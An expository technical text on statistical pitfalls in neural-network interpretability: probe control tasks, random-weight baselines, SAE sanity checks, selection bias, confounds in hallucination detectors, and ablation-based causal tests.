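In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label every time the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They tested probes on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

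| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is poor evidence that it found anything the linear probe missed. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but had a selectivity of 31.4.

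Control accuracy depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task with random labels and no ambiguity may be trivial and unlike real language.

A simpler protection is to put different words in the training and test sets. Random labels for one set of words don't predict the labels of another, so memorising words no longer helps. A joint test has no training set, but a researcher can shuffle the labels of whole words instead of individual tokens, as with whole documents.

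*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) builds the control for single neurons into the prompts. To find neurons that respond to "for" loops in Python, it compares prompts that contain real loops with prompts that contain the word "for" in places such as comments, strings and names. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by its standard deviation on ordinary code. A neuron that responds only to the word will score close to zero.

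### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple tests, found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many findings about neural networks need a similar check. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, runs the whole analysis on each, and computes

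p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

This formula is the same as the one for label shuffling, except that random networks replace the shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper applies this to probes for sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 film reviews and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the 0.05 level, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random networks.

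The other layers may still contain the information. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still pick up words such as "awful". In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By its final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training had clearly added something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

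Label shuffling does not show whether training put the information in the network. Comparing the trained network with random ones tests this, but does not account for labels that match something the network represents by chance. Suppose someone labels 20 sentences by tossing a coin, and by luck most of the "heads" sentences are sarcastic. A trained network that represents sarcasm may separate the two groups better than any random network, even though the labels are random. Label shuffling allows for this, because some shuffles produce equally lucky splits.

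| Comparison | What stays the same | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and inputs | The activations predict the labels better than chance |
| Control task | Network, inputs and one label per word | The result does not come from memorising words |
| Random weights | Inputs, labels and architecture | Training made the concept easier to detect |

Each kind of test needs a slightly different comparison with random networks. Individual neurons have no counterparts in another network, so a single-unit search should compare the best unit in each. For a probe, researchers should choose the layer and penalty again for every network. The raw statistics from a joint test are not comparable across networks, because units may be much more correlated in one network than another, but researchers can measure how many standard deviations each network's statistic is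 above the mean of its own label shuffles.

Another trained network can also be a useful baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicted what kind of response a 70-billion-parameter model would give to a prompt. Its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it beat all 200 label shuffles. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had never produced those responses. Some prompts were more ambiguous than others, and any competent model can represent that difference. Only about 14 points are therefore specific to the larger model, and part of that may only reflect a more detailed representation of the prompt.

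With enough data, even a trivial improvement on a baseline is statistically significant. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as successful only if it is both significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels and at least 5% better on average.

### Random baselines for SAE latents

Single-latent tests need a baseline for the SAE as well as for the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each SAE frozen. They kept the decoder's random starting directions in one version and the encoder's in another, where training could adjust only the threshold at which each latent fired and what it added to the reconstruction.

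One comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) measured the accuracy of the best single latent for each of several concepts, such as sentiment and programming language. With about 225 latents active at a time, the fully trained SAE and the one with a random decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50.

For detection, a random encoder is a fairer baseline than a random decoder, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and an SAE with a random decoder can still learn useful detectors. Compared with a random encoder, training the encoder adds about five points to the best latent's score. That gap is not much larger than the noise, since Chanin's repeated runs of what appears to be the same benchmark suggest that two single runs must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant.

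Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Chance alignment seems too weak to explain all of it. Gemma's dictionary has 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so the best of that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept. If the noise were equal in every direction, a concept with an effect size of 4 would have an effect size of only 0.36 along the best random direction, which would give an accuracy of about 57%. Real activations presumably vary along far fewer dimensions, which would make useful matches more common.

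The evidence that random baselines match trained SAEs is weaker for interventions. The trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 on a test of editing facts, such as the country a city is in, while the one with a random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. A third SAE matched the trained one, but its decoder directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points, so it could still learn a lot.

A positive result can also come from a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, automated interpretability scores were about as high as for the trained models. To check the scoring, they also replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise for every token, and the scores fell to near chance.

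Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network can therefore contain a good latent for the word "dog", and a single-unit test will find it. A latent for animals in general would be better evidence that the network had learned something.

### Choosing units and testing them on the same examples

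Choosing the best-looking units and then testing them on the examples used to choose them can make pure noise look convincing. Brain imaging had this problem too, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a 2009 study that traced implausibly large correlations between brain activity and behaviour to it. A short simulation shows the size of the effect:

1. Generate 1,000 columns of independent noise for 200 examples, and assign 100 of the examples to each class at random.
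2. Keep the ten columns with the largest z-scores in either direction, and reverse the negative ones.
3. Add the ten columns together and test the sum on the same 200 examples.
4. Generate 200 new examples and test the same sum on them.

In step 3, the ten columns have an average z-score of about 2.9, so their sum has a z-score of about 9.1 and an AUROC of about 0.82. In step 4, the z-score averages 0 and the AUROC averages 0.5.

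Shuffling the labels is a fair check only if the researcher repeats the column selection in step 2 inside every shuffle. The shuffles then also give z-scores of about 9.1, and the real result looks ordinary. If the researcher keeps the ten columns fixed and shuffles the labels only for the final test, the shuffles give z-scores around 0, and 9.1 looks like overwhelming evidence. Rerunning a whole subset scan on background inputs works because it also repeats the selection.

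The other remedy is to choose the units on one half of the examples and test them on the other half. This controls false alarms but loses power. With the hundred weak units in the earlier example, only about three of the ten chosen units would carry the concept, and the test on the second half would detect it about 17% of the time. The sum of squares over all 1,000 units requires no selection and detects the same concept 78% of the time.

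Joint tests can also produce false positives through selection, because a researcher still has to choose which set of neurons to test. If a researcher tests 32 layers at the 0.05 level and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false positive is 81% when the layers are independent. Real layers resemble one another, so the true figure is lower. Choosing a layer by its held-out score similarly inflates a probe's result. With 50 held-out examples per class, the best of 32 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on noise. An unbiased final score requires a third set of examples that was not used to train the probe or choose the layer.

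### How pooling collects weak traces of something else

If sentences with the concept are also longer, more formal or about different topics than those without it, the activations will differ between the classes for reasons unrelated to the concept. Testing on fresh examples does not help if they differ in the same ways. Joint tests are particularly likely to detect these unrelated differences because they are designed to add up effects too weak to see in any one unit.

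Suppose sentences in one class are longer by half a standard deviation, and each of 1,000 units has a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 with length but does not respond to the concept itself. Each unit then has an effect size of 0.1. With 100 examples per class, a Bonferroni search reports at least one unit about 30% of the time, while the joint sum-of-squares test, with its cutoff correctly set by shuffling, rejects the null hypothesis about 92% of the time. The rejection is correct because the classes' activations do differ, but they differ only because of length. A probe could not do better than length itself, which has an AUROC of 0.64 here, so its modest held-out score would at least suggest a problem, while the joint test's p-value would not.

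*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors for hallucinations, meaning claims in a model's answer that the supplied source does not support. The dataset, RAGTruth, mixes question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama 2 7B, 82% of the test answers in the structured-data task contained hallucinations, compared with about 34% in the other two.

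A rule that flags every answer in the structured-data task, and no others, catches 54% of the hallucinated answers and flags only 12% of the rest. It has an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the answers. The task's prompts are in JSON, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly.

| Detector | AUROC on all of RAGTruth | AUROC within each task | AUROC on SQuAD |
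|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every structured-data answer | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Classifier on SAE latents | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.48 |

ReDeEP was a leading detector that uses attention scores and the effect of feed-forward layers. No detector in the table did usefully better than chance on SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset. The scores within tasks suggest that the probe and the SAE classifier detected something besides the JSON format. But whatever they detected did not carry over to new questions, so it was probably not a general signal of hallucination.

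### Removing the confound

The surest remedy is matched pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. Wilam matched the two sets of prompts more loosely, by their overall mix of nearby code constructs rather than prompt by prompt. Matching helps all three kinds of test equally, but it is harder for something like hallucination, where the researcher does not control what the model writes.

A researcher who cannot match the examples beforehand can compare similar examples during the analysis. In RAGTruth, the researcher would compute the test statistic and shuffle the labels within each task, as with repeated answers to the same question. For a continuous confound such as length, sorting the sentences into five equally large groups and testing within each group typically removes about 90% of the difference.

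Another option is to predict each unit's activation from length and test what is left over. This removes only the effects of length that the prediction captures, so a straight-line fit can leave curved effects that a kernel test or neural network may pick up. In the Boltz-1 proteins, for example, nonlinear probes still beat chance after Jedryszek and colleagues had made the averages equal.

None of these adjustments works if the confound and the concept always occur together, and only new data could separate them. If every hallucinated answer came from a JSON prompt and no accurate one did, removing the effect of JSON would also remove the effect of hallucination, so a null result would be uninformative.

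None of this will rule out confounds that nobody thought of. Testing on a dataset from a different source gives some protection if that dataset does not share them. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this even for methods that use no labels, because ReDeEP's settings had to be tuned to each dataset. Its AUROC for Llama 3 8B on a second dataset was 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.62 with settings tuned on the second dataset itself.

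### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a test with none of these problems may not show whether the model uses the concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

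The usual next step is to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Ablation removes a unit's information by replacing its activation with zero or with its average. To do the same for a direction w of length 1, with an average reading of m, the researcher replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − (w·a − m)w.

For a set S of SAE latents, where latent j has activation fⱼ, average f̄ⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ, the replacement is

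a′ = a − Σ (fⱼ − f̄ⱼ)dⱼ, summing over the latents in S.

Shifting along a direction w changes the activations a to a + cw, where c is a fixed amount. Shifting a set of neurons adds a chosen amount to each neuron's activation.

Ablating one unit can fail to reveal its contribution if another unit backs it up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

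| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting either unit alone to 0 has no effect, so a researcher who ablates units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Setting both to 0 shows that the network depends on them, and so does raising A to 1 when X is 0.

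Diffuse concepts produce the same result without any exact copies. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.03 to a total, and the model's answer changes only if the total falls below 1. Ablating one neuron lowers the total from 3 to 2.97, and the answer doesn't change until 67 neurons are ablated.

Removing one direction can fail for a similar reason. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, a new probe could still detect the concept after the Fisher direction was removed, and later layers might be able to as well.

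"Redundancy" can also mean that the effects of two latents overlap, so removing both has a smaller effect than the sum of removing each separately. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed 20 pairs of related latents from a model of single cells. The joint effect was typically about 74% of the sum of the separate effects, so adding up single ablations would overstate the latents' importance. With backups, as in the table, the joint effect would be larger than the sum, and single ablations would miss the latents' importance.

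Ablating part of a network can also understate that part's role. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. They also describe the opposite error in research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing seems to have disturbed other circuits that depend on that region, so its effect overstated the region's own role.

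### Why a set needs a random control

Removing a large set of units solves the problem of backups, but removing enough units of any kind will damage a model. The effect of removing a set is therefore informative only when compared with the effect of removing other sets of the same size.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine selected latents at the last token of the prompt cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 controls, each removing a random set of nine latents chosen to fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. The paper also gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but this compares accuracy before and after the ablation on the same prompts. Ranking the selected set against only 20 random sets cannot give a p-value below about 0.048.

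Two sets of latents can be matched one by one and still produce edits of different sizes. If ten latents each contribute a vector of length 1 and their decoder directions are perpendicular, removing all ten moves the activations by √10, or about 3.2. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, as related latents might, removing them moves the activations by √55, or about 7.4. Removing a random set could then look harmless partly because it changes the activations less than half as much as removing the related set. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the total edit.

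Without random controls, a set can seem more important than it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads of Geneformer, a model of gene activity, by how well they recovered known relationships between genes. Removing 20 random heads made the model significantly worse at predicting the effects of changes to genes, and the paper concludes that the top-ranked heads mattered less than random ones.

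Random controls are still useful for single latents, although removing random latents usually has very little effect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar strength. Removing the random latents had almost no effect on the model's prediction, so nearly all the damage from removing the single-token latents was specific to them.

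### Do discovery scores predict the effect of an intervention?

Researchers often rank latents by how closely they track something in ordinary text, then intervene on the top ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such rankings predict what the interventions do. It used SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as naming a country's capital. The outcome was the log-probability the model gave the answer.

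Observing a model on ordinary text cannot by itself show whether the activations a probe reads affect the output. Suppose two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first alone has no effect on the output. In general, observed examples show how the output varies along directions in which the activations vary naturally, while an intervention may move them in a direction in which they never vary in the examples.

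The alternative is to look inside the model. For an intervention that changes the activations H by Δ, Guo and colleagues define its attribution as

α = E[Δ·∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient, or how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it. They also computed ρ, the change that a linear probe would predict for the same intervention, and proved that the difference between them has three parts:

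ρ − α = s + c − e.

The first part, s, arises when the slope across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. The second, c, arises when other activations change with the latent in ordinary text but not during the intervention, as in the example of two equal activations. The third, e, arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. This part is zero for a fixed shift but can matter for ablation, which changes a latent only where it fires.

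For latents chosen by FDFI, a method that allows for correlations between them, the attribution of a shift was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. The attribution predicted the direction of the effect much better than the probe did. When ablating a latent changed the output, the gradient on that prompt had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

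The probe's success rate is below 50%, worse than a coin toss, partly because Guo and colleagues counted predictions of exactly zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, while the ablation removed the latent wherever it fired. About a third of the FDFI latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a real attribution but a predicted change of almost zero, mostly because they never fired on the last token. Each probe was also fitted to at most 11 prompts, which makes its coefficient noisy, though Guo and colleagues report that checks for sampling noise led to the same conclusion.

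The choice of score affected which latents looked best. Across the four models, the latent with the largest effect when shifted by its maximum observed activation could be identified in 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution ranked that latent first in 16 of them, the FDFI score in three, and the probe coefficient in one. But attribution only approximates the effects of small changes, and it became inaccurate for most latents when the shift was five times as large.

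Guo and colleagues also used each score to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated those sets on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. The researchers planned this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the single-latent ablations.

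These experiments concern latents that track the model's confidence in an answer, and the gap may be a different size for latents that track a labelled concept such as deception. A large effect also may not be specific to one answer. The latents that most change the probability of "Turkish" could be changing the probability of every language, and a researcher would have to measure the probabilities of the other answers to find out.
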